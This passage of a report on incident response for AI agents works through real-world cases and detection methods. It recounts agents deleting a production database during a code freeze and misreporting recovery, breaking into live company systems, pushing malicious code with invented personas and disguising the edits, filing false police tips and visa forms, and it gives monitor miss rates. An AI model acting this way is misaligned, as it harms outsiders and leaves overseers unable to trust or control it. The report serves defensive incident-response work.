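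| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Mention, under behaviour | Mention, under behaviour | Mention, under privilege | Mention, under accountability |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Outline | Outline, if the deviation compromises the operator's limits | Outline, with preventive measures | Mention, in limits on communication between agents |
| OWASP | Mention: "Tool Misuse and Exploitation", "Rogue Agents" | Mention: "Agent Goal Hijack", if an attacker causes it | Mention: "Identity and Privilege Abuse" | Nothing by name; "Cascading Failures" is nearest |
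| Microsoft | Mention: "excessive agency" | Mention: "misinterpretation of instructions" | Mention: "incorrect permissions" | Mention: "insufficient transparency and accountability" |

The guides give the least help with accountability. They recognise that it is hard to tell which component caused an action, but none explains how to investigate a delegation chain. The Coalition for Secure AI does divide duties in advance, making providers responsible for the model's robustness and built-in safeguards, and the organisations that use it responsible for prompts, monitoring and incident detection. It has since published a separate *Shared Responsibility Framework* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026). Dividing duties between companies is useful when a supplier's model fails, but it would not have helped OpenAI, where the agents, tests and staff all belonged to one organisation.

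### Do the October practices help ordinary companies?

One objection to the October document is that it serves the few companies that build powerful models and neglects the many that only use them. Its title refers to "training and evaluation", and the agencies say only that the practices "may also apply to deployers". In *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, Hale (2026) stresses unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, which most businesses never handle. However, in a press release, NSA urges every organisation that uses the technology to adopt the practices, although the release mainly describes incidents during testing.

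The objection is weaker than the title suggests, because a company with a payment agent could carry out almost everything under the first practice. It could let the agent draft payments but not send them, state the approval rule in the agent's instructions, route the agent's connections through a monitored gateway and build a switch to stop it. Only the part about copies of model weights assumes that the company controls the model.

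It applies more strongly to the later stages. A company that rents a model can switch off its own agent but not the model, and it may see only part of the model's reasoning. If the fault lies in the model, the company needs its supplier to find the cause and fix it. A small firm is also unlikely to have outside auditors or a team that can run a drill.

Agents can cause incidents in everyday use as well as in laboratory tests. In August 2026, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026), an AI assistant in Australia changed a gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The Australian Cyber Security Centre linked the incident to the warning in *Careful Adoption* about specification gaming, in which an agent technically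 achieves its objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention.

It is doubtful whether this counts as a control incident, because the US definition concerns limits imposed by the agent's operator, and the booking rules were the gym's. Even if it does count, the gym would have to repair its bookings without access to the agent's trajectory, and the October practices are mostly instructions for the agent's operator.

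Parnes (2026) makes a similar complaint in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece arguing that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies do want operators to set up a channel for reports from affected outsiders and to coordinate with them during an incident. But the practices are voluntary, and a victim can only use the channel if it knows whose agent is responsible, which Hugging Face did not know when it contained the July intrusion.

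Ordinary incident response still worked fairly well in that case. But victims have no quick way to find the operator and obtain the agent's records, and they cannot fully solve either problem by improving their own playbooks.

### Should old frameworks grow, or should agents have new ones?

At a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, Raunak and Cihon asked more than 400 participants whether existing guidance was sufficient for incidents caused by AI agents, and whether those incidents were really any different from others. NIST's invitation had referred to "a new class of incidents", but Raunak and Cihon reminded participants that the US government's AI Action Plan calls for putting AI incident response into "existing incident response doctrine".

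There is considerable support for extending existing security practices to AI. In *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026), NIST staff expect the security controls for AI systems to be "largely" similar to those for any other software. The Cyber AI Profile is a planned guide to applying NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST (2026) concludes from more than 1,400 comments on the draft and an earlier workshop that organisations want practical guidance that builds on their existing security practices. ASIS International notes that *Careful Adoption* takes the same position.

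NIST also asked the public for information on securing AI agents, and organisations responded in March 2026. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026), a paper on these responses, refers both to established standards, including SP 800-61, and to OWASP's new list for agents, so an organisation can evidently use both kinds of document at once. The paper also raises the question of whether security rules will affect the economics of AI, which matters here because a separate framework would mean a second set of procedures to maintain and rehearse.

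Proponents of new guidance argue that existing procedures make assumptions that don't hold for agents. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Defending AI Systems* (2025) argues that increasingly autonomous agents bring problems that traditional playbooks "simply weren't designed to handle". RockCyber, a consultancy, argues more narrowly that existing incident definitions and playbooks are not wrong, but were written with a human attacker using tools in mind.

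These positions all keep detection, containment and recovery. The coalition maps its framework onto the six functions of SP 800-61, and the US agencies tie their practices to the same NIST framework. Japan AISI presents its additions as a layer over the existing cycle and states that they do not replace it. The positions differ on whether guidance for security incidents can also cover an agent that causes harm without an attacker.

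In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) listed three roles that AI might play in an incident. It can be the victim, a deceiver that helps an attacker or a defender, or a "force-multiplier" that makes either side more effective. None of these roles covers an agent that breaks into another company without being instructed to. Nelson asked workshop participants which examples would justify new guidance. OpenAI's agents had started their message board two days before the workshop, but outsiders did not yet know about it.

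NIST published its report on the workshop, IR 8621, in November. NIST's summary, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists an update of SP 800-61 among the main areas for future work. NIST also plans to explore new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents, and to work on monitoring, evidence, information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users.

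The update may not solve the problem for companies that use agents. The version that Raunak and Cihon planned in May was for attacks on AI, and their separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction were to focus on harm to national security and public safety. If NIST keeps to that plan, an incident in which an agent pays forty invoices too early might fall outside both.

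## How do responders decide whether an agent's action was unauthorised?

Under the password playbook, responders decide whether an action was authorised by checking whether the employee really took it. An employee who did presumably had access, knew the rules and was doing their job. An agent can have access without knowing the rules or sticking to its task, so responders need to check separately whether its credentials made the action possible, whether policy allowed it and whether the task called for it.

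### Three questions about authority

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent 12 days building an application with a Replit coding agent. On 18 July he announced that the agent had deleted his production database, which held his live data. The database contained records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Ground News' *Replit CEO Apologizes, Rolls Out New Safeguards After AI Deletes Production Database* (2025).

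The agent's credentials allowed it to delete production data, so a log of permissions would have shown nothing wrong. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post reproduced by LatestLY that an agent "in development" had deleted the data, and said this should never be possible. The deletion was still clearly unauthorised, because policy prohibited it and building an application does not require erasing its data. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", as SFist (2025) reports.

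Responders can use access logs to check whether the agent's credentials allowed the action. To check whether the task called for it, they need the original request and the trajectory. Policy is harder to check because it includes the agent's instructions, the operator's standing rules and the rules of whoever owns the system the agent is using. An operator cannot give permission on behalf of somebody else. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in which an agent was helping a researcher with a statistics project. The agent found a working access token on a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query the agency's database without paying the required fee. The token worked and the project needed the data, but the agency had not agreed to provide it for free.

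An action was unauthorised if policy forbade it. If policy did not cover the action and the task did not call for it, responders have to decide whether there was an implied limit.

### Finding the cause

An unauthorised action can have four kinds of cause, and each needs a different first response. Before looking for the cause, responders should stop any activity that is still doing harm and save the trajectory. They can then work down the table until a row explains the action.

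| Cause | Evidence for it | First response | Evidence that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked by an attacker | The agent read instructions from somebody with no authority over it, then acted on them | Remove the instructions, find other agents that read them and call in the security team | The agent does the same thing in a test without those instructions |
| Wrongly instructed | An authorised person asked for the action, or set a task that the agent could not finish within the rules | Withdraw the instruction everywhere it is in use and tell its author | The agent's reasoning shows that it recognised a limit and ignored it |
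| Wrongly configured | The agent's permissions, tools or information about its surroundings were not what the operator intended | Correct the setting and look for other agents that share it | The agent noticed the error and took advantage of it |
| Uninstructed | Nothing above explains the action | Take the model off similar work, search earlier runs for the same behaviour and check whether this is a control incident | Responders find an instruction, legitimate or hidden, that asked for the action |

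Responders check for attacks first because an attacker may still be active and may be targeting other agents. Uninstructed actions come last because responders can only recognise them by ruling out the other causes. Working by elimination can excuse the agent too easily, since almost every incident involves some vague instruction or loose setting. Responders can ask whether a careful employee with the same instructions and information would have done the same thing. If not, the instruction or setting may have contributed and still needs fixing, but it does not explain the action.

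The Replit deletion counts as uninstructed because there was no sign of an attacker and the instructions were explicit. The agent should not have had access to the production database, but a careful employee with that access would have left the data alone during a freeze. The classification would change to "wrongly configured" if the trajectory showed that the freeze order was no longer in the model's context. According to Fortune (2025), Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones and adding a planning-only mode. These changes limit the damage an agent can do if it ignores an instruction, but they do not make it more likely to obey.

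Responders should be wary of asking the agent what happened. When a language model explains its past behaviour, it writes new text, which may be plausible but false. Replit's agent said that it had "panicked" and called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment". It also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. The reasoning an agent wrote before the action is better evidence, though it can also be incomplete.

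### A classification that changed

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar events. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models had broken into the live systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of data. The prompt told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environment.

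In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. In the table's terms, it thought the agents were wrongly configured. That was a reasonable first answer, because a human tester who had been told that everything was simulated might also have attacked whatever they found.

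The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

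Anthropic later edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and ran the model again. The model still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. In September Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models kept to their assigned exercises and in some cases tried to stop.

Responders can replay the incident with one suspected cause changed and everything else kept the same, to see whether the behaviour persists. This is one of the best ways to tell a bad configuration from an uninstructed action. They should run the replay several times, and in a simulation. The result is good evidence but not proof, because the model may treat the replay as a test and behave differently.

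Whether an agent's actions count as unauthorised can also change partway through a run. The configuration error explains why Opus 4.7 began its attack, but it does much less to explain why the model continued after recognising that the company was real.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026. It was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them, in 122 runs. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff declared an incident and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

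They found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

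The agents' credentials clearly covered internet access, since UK AISI had deliberately granted it so that they could download tools. There was almost no policy on how they should treat outsiders. Staff had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because they had not thought models with alignment training needed that instruction. But the agents' task was to break into a simulated network, which did not require deceiving real people.

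"Uninstructed" is a better answer than "wrongly instructed", although there is a fairly good case for the latter. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed. And when somebody publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which a careful security tester would not have done.

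That answer is provisional because the institute's technical report, as quoted by Willison, calls it "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that it was acting against real people. If further analysis shows that Mythos 5 took them for characters in an exercise, more of the blame would fall on the prompt, which could have specified who was off limits.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

Operators cannot list everything an agent must not do, so the US definition of a control incident includes implicit limits. To establish what those limits were, responders can consider the purpose of the written rules, whether the action affected somebody who had not agreed to it, and what the person who set the task would have said if the agent had asked.

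In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed several cases that test this approach, including models running commands on an outside server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting round restrictions on data. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it came across a police form for tips about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented sighting. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and Anthropic did not discover the submission until 28 September.

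The instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny notes that they did not mention forms. These rules seem designed to keep the test from affecting outsiders, so a false report to the police broke an implied limit. But Anthropic had told the model to perform tasks on live pages that nobody had checked, and Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content. On this evidence, "wrongly instructed" is the best label, because somebody should have foreseen that the model would submit a form. The label would change to "uninstructed" if the model's reasoning showed that it expected the police to believe the tip.

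Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's live website. They filed one in May and 19 in August, and the department had not processed any when the applications came to light, according to *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents did this after their practice environments failed to load.

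The form was open to the public, so submitting it required no credentials. The broken practice environment was a configuration fault, but a careful employee would have reported it instead of sending forms to the government. The filings were therefore uninstructed, unless the task had offered the live site as an alternative. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour it disclosed in October to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. If someone had noticed the application in May and searched for others like it, the 19 in August might not have happened.

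Vague instructions can seem to permit the action that did the harm. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The request clearly allowed some deletion, but the word "shared" implied that the agent should check whether anyone needed a file before deleting it. If the agent had no way to find out, the fault lies with the instruction. If it saw that the file was in use and deleted it anyway, the action was uninstructed. Operators should expect agents to have clearer permission for actions that are harder to undo.

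Approvals can be just as ambiguous. Suppose the payment agent did ask for approval, and the manager clicked "approve" forty times in a minute. The manager clearly had not read the requests, but the agent did what the operator required. If the screen showed the right amounts and recipients, the payments were authorised, and the fault lies in an approval step that let the manager click through that fast. If the screen showed only "continue with task?", the manager did not approve any specific payment. If the agent misdescribed the payments, the approval does not count. The same would have been true if the open-source maintainer had accepted Mythos 5's code because people who did not exist had vouched for it. Responders therefore need a record of exactly what the approver saw and for how long.

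### Scoring severity

The cause of an incident does not determine how urgent it is. A hijacked agent may only send a trivial email, while a badly worded instruction can lead an agent to delete a company's records. A simple severity score can add up four factors, each rated from 0 to 3.

| Factor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Test environment only | The operator's own live systems | One outside person or organisation | Several outside people or organisations |
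| Reversibility | No real damage | Recoverable loss | Real cost to recover | Irreversible or critical harm |
| Sensitivity | Public or invented data | Routine internal data | Personal data or confidential records | Credentials, money, health or safety |
| Continuing activity | Stopped, and the cause is gone | Stopped, but the cause remains | Unclear | Still going on |

The levels for reversibility come from Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model sorted the complaints by how much harm users described, and nobody has verified them. About 79% fell into the two lowest levels and 3.4% into the highest. A company that logs every complaint about its agents should probably expect most to be minor, and it needs a score that identifies the few serious ones.

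An incident that scores 0 to 4 might go to the team that runs the agent, 5 to 7 to an incident commander, and 8 or more to both the commander and senior managers. Replit's responders would have scored the deletion at 8 when they first heard about it, so they would have called senior managers. The agent damaged one customer's data (2), reportedly beyond recovery (3), and the data included records about named people (2). The deletion was over, but the agent could still reach production databases (1).

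Lemkin then found that restoring the database did work, which lowers reversibility from 3 to 1 and the total to 6. Once Replit had separated the databases, continuing activity would fall to 0 and the total to 5. The agent's false statement about recovery had therefore added two points, enough to change who had to deal with the case. Responders could have caught the error early by trying a restore or reading Replit's documentation. According to a passage quoted by The Stack, a rollback includes "any database changes".

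Adding the factors is crude, because one step in reach doesn't necessarily matter as much as one step in sensitivity. The total is useful only for deciding which case to handle first and whom to wake up. Responders should stop ongoing harm immediately, even if the total is low.

A score based on actual damage also understates near-misses. The attempt on the open-source project did no known harm, but UK AISI admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. Responders can score such an event twice, once for what happened and once for what would have happened if the last barrier had failed.

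### What Gray Swan's cheating rates measure

Knowing how often each model misbehaves would give responders a better idea of what to suspect. Figures published by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026 appear to provide this information. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents running on 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

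The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Faisal explains that an agent could cheat by tampering with the program that scores it, by reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or by crossing a boundary. The deletion from the shared store was one example. Gray Swan calculates each model's cheating rate in every scenario, then averages those rates. If each scenario had only one variant, a model would do 125 runs, and a rate of 0.8% would mean it cheated once.

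These are not rates of incidents in ordinary use. The average gives all 25 scenarios equal weight, however rarely such situations come up at work, and an agent can cheat without causing an incident. A company would have to estimate something more like this:

incidents per task = (share of tasks that offer a tempting shortcut) × (share of those in which the agent takes it) × (share of those that cause an incident)

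Gray Swan measures something close to the middle term, which is how often a model cheats when a task offers a shortcut. If one task in 500 offered a shortcut and one cheat in ten caused an incident (both numbers are invented), a cheating rate of 0.8% would give about 1.6 incidents per million tasks, and a rate of 62.8% would give about 126. The gap between the models remains large, but the absolute numbers depend almost entirely on the company's own work and safeguards.

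Other measurements vary just as widely. In cybersecurity tests, agents went out of bounds in about 8% of UK AISI's runs, while Anthropic's search found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model getting round restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. The rate per task could be higher, because a completion is a single output and a long task may contain hundreds. At 0.01% per completion, a task with 200 independent completions would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one such event.

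A low rate of misbehaviour on one test also does not guarantee good behaviour on another. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, September 2026) found that the model attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Two months later, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. OpenAI may have improved the model, or the two tests may measure different tendencies. Either way, a responder should not rule out an uninstructed action because the agent's model scores well.

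There is no good public figure for how often agents act without authorisation in ordinary use. In September Anthropic said the behaviour in its July incidents was unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That may be true of break-ins on that scale, but its October disclosures included the statistics project, in which the agent had an ordinary task. US congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic how many times in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers, and complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not answered.

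## How can a harmful sequence of permitted steps be detected?

Most alarms check one action at a time, so a company may not notice some of its agents' unauthorised actions. Bhushan (2026) points out in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* that the agents in UK AISI's tests went beyond the limits set for them without escaping the sandbox.

An alarm of this kind would miss the agent that compiled a file on an employee's working hours, because the agent had permission for every step. To catch such an agent, a detector has to compare the whole sequence of steps with the task.

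### Sudden, gradual and slow departures

A sudden departure happens within a few steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents doing long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model in some runs fell into a "meltdown" loop from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear link to how full the model's context window was (the amount of text it can take in at once), so an operator can't predict them from the length of a run.

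Gradual goal drift happens over one long task, with no single step where it begins. One cause is compaction, in which the software around the model replaces older parts of a long trajectory with a summary. *Governance Decay* (2026) found that these summaries can drop the operator's rules without warning. Rules specific to one deployment, such as a limit on refunds, are more likely to be dropped than general norms. A simple defence is to keep the rules outside the text that the software summarises, although this works only for written rules. Software can also search the context after each compaction and raise an alert if a rule is missing.

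An agent's behaviour can change slowly over many tasks, often after the operator updates the model or a tool, or as notes accumulate in the agent's memory. Each run may look normal. For example, a refund agent that used to ask the customer a question in one case out of ten might now ask in one out of twenty.

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) gives a reason to expect such changes when an operator switches models. The study analysed 27,803 trajectories from 80 models, sampled from a collection of 345,667. It built a set of behavioural traits from habits that stay stable when a model changes tasks but differ between models. But it compared models with each other and did not follow a working agent through an update, so the size of the change in practice is uncertain.

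### How easily do agents drift?

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured gradual drift by having agents manage a simulated investment fund. Each agent had a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News stories and emails then pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, but none contained an instruction to switch.

The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent put into suitable stocks when left alone, minus the share it put into them under pressure. An agent that went from 80% to 60% would score 0.2. The researchers tested four models, now old, with 20 random variations of each run. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly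 in every case.

In a harder version, agents had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to the original one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Agents failed to sell unsuitable stocks they already held more often than they bought new unsuitable ones. A monitor that checks only for bad actions will not detect these omissions.

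Arike and colleagues also tested whether length alone causes drift. Replacing the temporary phase with filler text of the same length produced much less drift in nearly every case. Replacing the agent's earlier replies with meaningless sentences produced more drift as the number of examples grew, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, so it remains tentative.

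Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then let these models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across settings. Switching to a better model halfway through a task may therefore not correct the drift, because the new model reads the old trajectory.

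Agents can also drift while doing ordinary programming. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and then 12 tasks in a row, with arguments against the rule in the code comments. In one experiment, the rule was to save time by reusing an earlier login check, which the comments described as insecure. GPT-5 mini broke the rule in every run by the ninth task, whereas two other models rarely broke it.

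The agents in these experiments mostly drifted towards security and privacy, which some operators might approve of. But an operator who checked only the first task would have thought the agent was following instructions, and anyone able to edit the comments could exploit the same tendency.

### Rules over sequences

The simplest detector enforces rules about the order of steps, such as "no payment without an earlier approval". It keeps a list of the agent's tool calls and their results. When the agent proposes another call, the detector checks whether adding it to the list would break a rule. If so, it blocks the call or raises an alert.

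*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks an agent's proposed tool calls against rules about what must happen first. One rule lets a shop's customer-service agent open an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. If the agent proposes a call that breaks the rule, Agent-C makes the model generate another one.

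In tests based on a shop and an airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 77.4% of the time on its own and 100% of the time with Agent-C. GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%. Perfect compliance is to be expected, because Agent-C does not run a call that breaks a rule. The more useful finding is that the rules did not make the agents worse at their tasks. They completed slightly more of them, with Claude's success rate rising from 71.8% to 75.2%.

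Rules miss whatever their writers did not foresee. Few companies would think to write a rule against reading the project schedule, the calendars and the team's messages in the same task. A loosely written rule can also fail, for instance if the agent gets approval for one payment and then makes another. But when an operator can state a limit exactly, few methods work better than a rule. Saebo and colleagues found that searching the agents' code for a fixed pattern was more reliable than asking a language model whether the agents had broken the rule.

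### Comparison with an expected procedure

Businesses had a similar problem long before AI agents, because employees also skip steps and add their own. Process mining studies business processes through the logs they leave. One branch, conformance checking, compares what happened with what should have happened. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) describes alignment as the state-of-the-art method and notes that the leading vendors of process-mining tools have built conformance checking into their products.

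An alignment matches as many steps as possible between the expected procedure and the actual one, while keeping both in order. Each skipped or extra step adds a penalty, while matched steps add none. There are usually several ways to line up the two sequences, so the software looks for the one with the lowest total penalty, which *Federated Conformance Checking* (2025) calls the "optimal" alignment.

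Suppose an agent should process a refund in six steps: read the request, verify the customer, look up the order, propose a refund, get approval and pay. Instead, it reads the request, looks up the order, exports a table of customer data and pays.

| Expected step | What the agent did | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Read the request | 0 |
| Verify the customer | Skipped | 1 |
| Look up the order | Looked up the order | 0 |
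| None | Exported a table | 1 |
| Propose a refund | Skipped | 1 |
| Get approval | Skipped | 1 |
| Pay | Paid | 0 |

The total cost is 4. If nothing had matched, the agent would have skipped six steps and added four, at a cost of 10. The fit compares the two:

fit = 1 − (cost of the best alignment) / (cost if nothing matched) = 1 − 4/10 = 0.6

This number is hard to interpret because the method treats all steps as equally important. An agent that followed the whole procedure but made four extra lookups would also have a cost of 4. Its fit would be 1 − 4/16 = 0.75, not much better than that of an agent that paid without approval.

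The operator can fix this by giving important steps a higher cost. If skipping approval costs 10, the bad run costs 13 out of a possible 19, and its fit falls to 1 − 13/19, or about 0.32. The careful run costs 4 out of a possible 25, so its fit rises to 0.84.

An agent can skip an important step in a long procedure and still have a high fit. If it completed 99 steps of a 100-step procedure and skipped only the approval, its fit would be about 0.95 even with the higher penalty. An operator should therefore set an alert for each skipped control as well as for a low fit.

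Alignment also doesn't check whether the agent did each step properly. An agent that completed all six steps but paid the wrong person would have a perfect fit of 1, unless the operator also compared the payment details. The method also needs an expected procedure, which an open-ended task may not have. Operators can draft one from past runs, using process mining to see where an agent's behaviour varies, as *Agentic AI Process Observability* (2025) does.

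### When is improvisation legitimate?

Agents often leave a plan for good reasons. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that built video games from scratch, in runs averaging about 1,000 model calls. A language model reviewed a sample of each agent's operations and judged whether each one still served the task, including any changes approved along the way, and whether it followed the agent's original plan.

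Between 96% and 100% of the operations still served the task. But on large games, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's operations that followed its plan fell from 100% at the start to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run. Nearly all the unplanned work was useful, and much of it covered features approved after the agent wrote its plan. An alarm based on the original plan would have interrupted this work, so the operator has to update the expected procedure whenever someone approves a change.

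These results are more reassuring than the drift experiments, perhaps because nobody was pushing the agents towards another goal. The few real violations mostly concerned how the agents worked, such as starting to write code when they only had permission to plan.

That distinction suggests how to set the penalties for deviations in an alignment. Extra lookups and tests can carry little or no penalty, because an agent may need them to solve an unexpected problem. Skipping a safeguard should carry a large penalty, however sensible the agent's reason. If the approval system is down, a refund agent can look for another way to reach the manager, but it can't decide that this refund needs no approval.

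### Statistical baselines

A statistical baseline needs no written procedure. The operator describes each past run in numbers, such as how many records the agent read, which tools it used and how often it asked for help. Software estimates the normal range from these numbers and raises an alert if a new run falls too far outside it.

A detector's accuracy depends heavily on how it represents a run as numbers. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) first turned each step into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged these lists across the run and looked for unusual averages. This method scored below 0.70 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses anomalies or raises false alarms. It scored poorly because one strange step among 50 hardly changes the average. Comparing the run with its task raised the score to about 0.82, but this version still ignored the order of steps,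 so the paper then used a model that accounts for order.

A baseline also misses bad behaviour that is common. By the time 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were using the message board, an agent that ignored it would have looked unusual. If the software recalculates the baseline every week, it will also gradually come to treat a slow change as normal.

To catch slow change, an operator can keep a fixed set of tasks and rerun it after every update. The set needs to be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. If the refund agent used to ask a question in 10% of cases, 100 tasks should produce about 10 questions, with a standard deviation of 3, so seeing only 5 could easily be chance. In 400 tasks, the operator would expect 40 questions, with a standard deviation of 6, so seeing only 20 would be strong evidence of a change. The change may be harmless, because the new model may need fewer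 questions, so someone has to read a few of the runs to find out.

### A second model that reads the trajectory

A second language model can look for problems that nobody described in advance. The software gives it the task, the operator's rules and the trajectory so far, then asks whether the agent is still doing its job and, if not, where it first went wrong. Depending on the answer, the software lets the agent continue, pauses it or calls a person.

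In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do this. They took nearly 32,000 sound trajectories, inserted an error into a copy of each and had a language model continue from there, so they knew where each bad run went wrong. In some of these runs the agent failed at the task, in some it wasted steps, and in some it carried on when it should have stopped.

The trained model found about 82% of the bad runs and correctly identified the faulty step in about 54%. Four untrained models found between 28% and 70% of the bad runs and identified the faulty step less than 10% of the time. Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models would not solve the problem, but the largest they tested had only eight billion parameters, so their result is weak evidence about today's leading models.

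The detector found bad runs almost as well on a kind of work absent from its training data, but it was much worse at locating the error. Responders should therefore treat the step it flags as a place to start reading.

The test also makes the detector look more practical than it is, because half of the runs were bad. The published figures imply that the detector would flag roughly one good run in six. If one run in 1,000 were bad, 10,000 runs would produce about 8 correct alerts and 1,700 false ones.

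In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, a second model checks tool calls in place of a person. Anthropic wants this two-stage check to catch overeager actions, such as when an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. According to gu-log (2026), the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also cleared some calls it should have flagged, which raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17% in a sample of only 52.

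Ambiguous permissions make detection much harder. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 permitted ones. Most real work is probably less confusing, but the result suggests that a second model can't make up for unclear instructions.

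Gradual drift is hard to detect because each action looks plausible given the ones before it. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a supervising model to detect and correct drift during the run. A model that reads a long trajectory may also start to share the agent's point of view, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did when it analysed the attack on Hugging Face. It may help to give the reviewing model the original request again at each check and to leave out the agent's justifications.

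### How many false alarms can a team handle?

Even a very accurate detector raises many false alarms if it checks every step. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run of 200 steps is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

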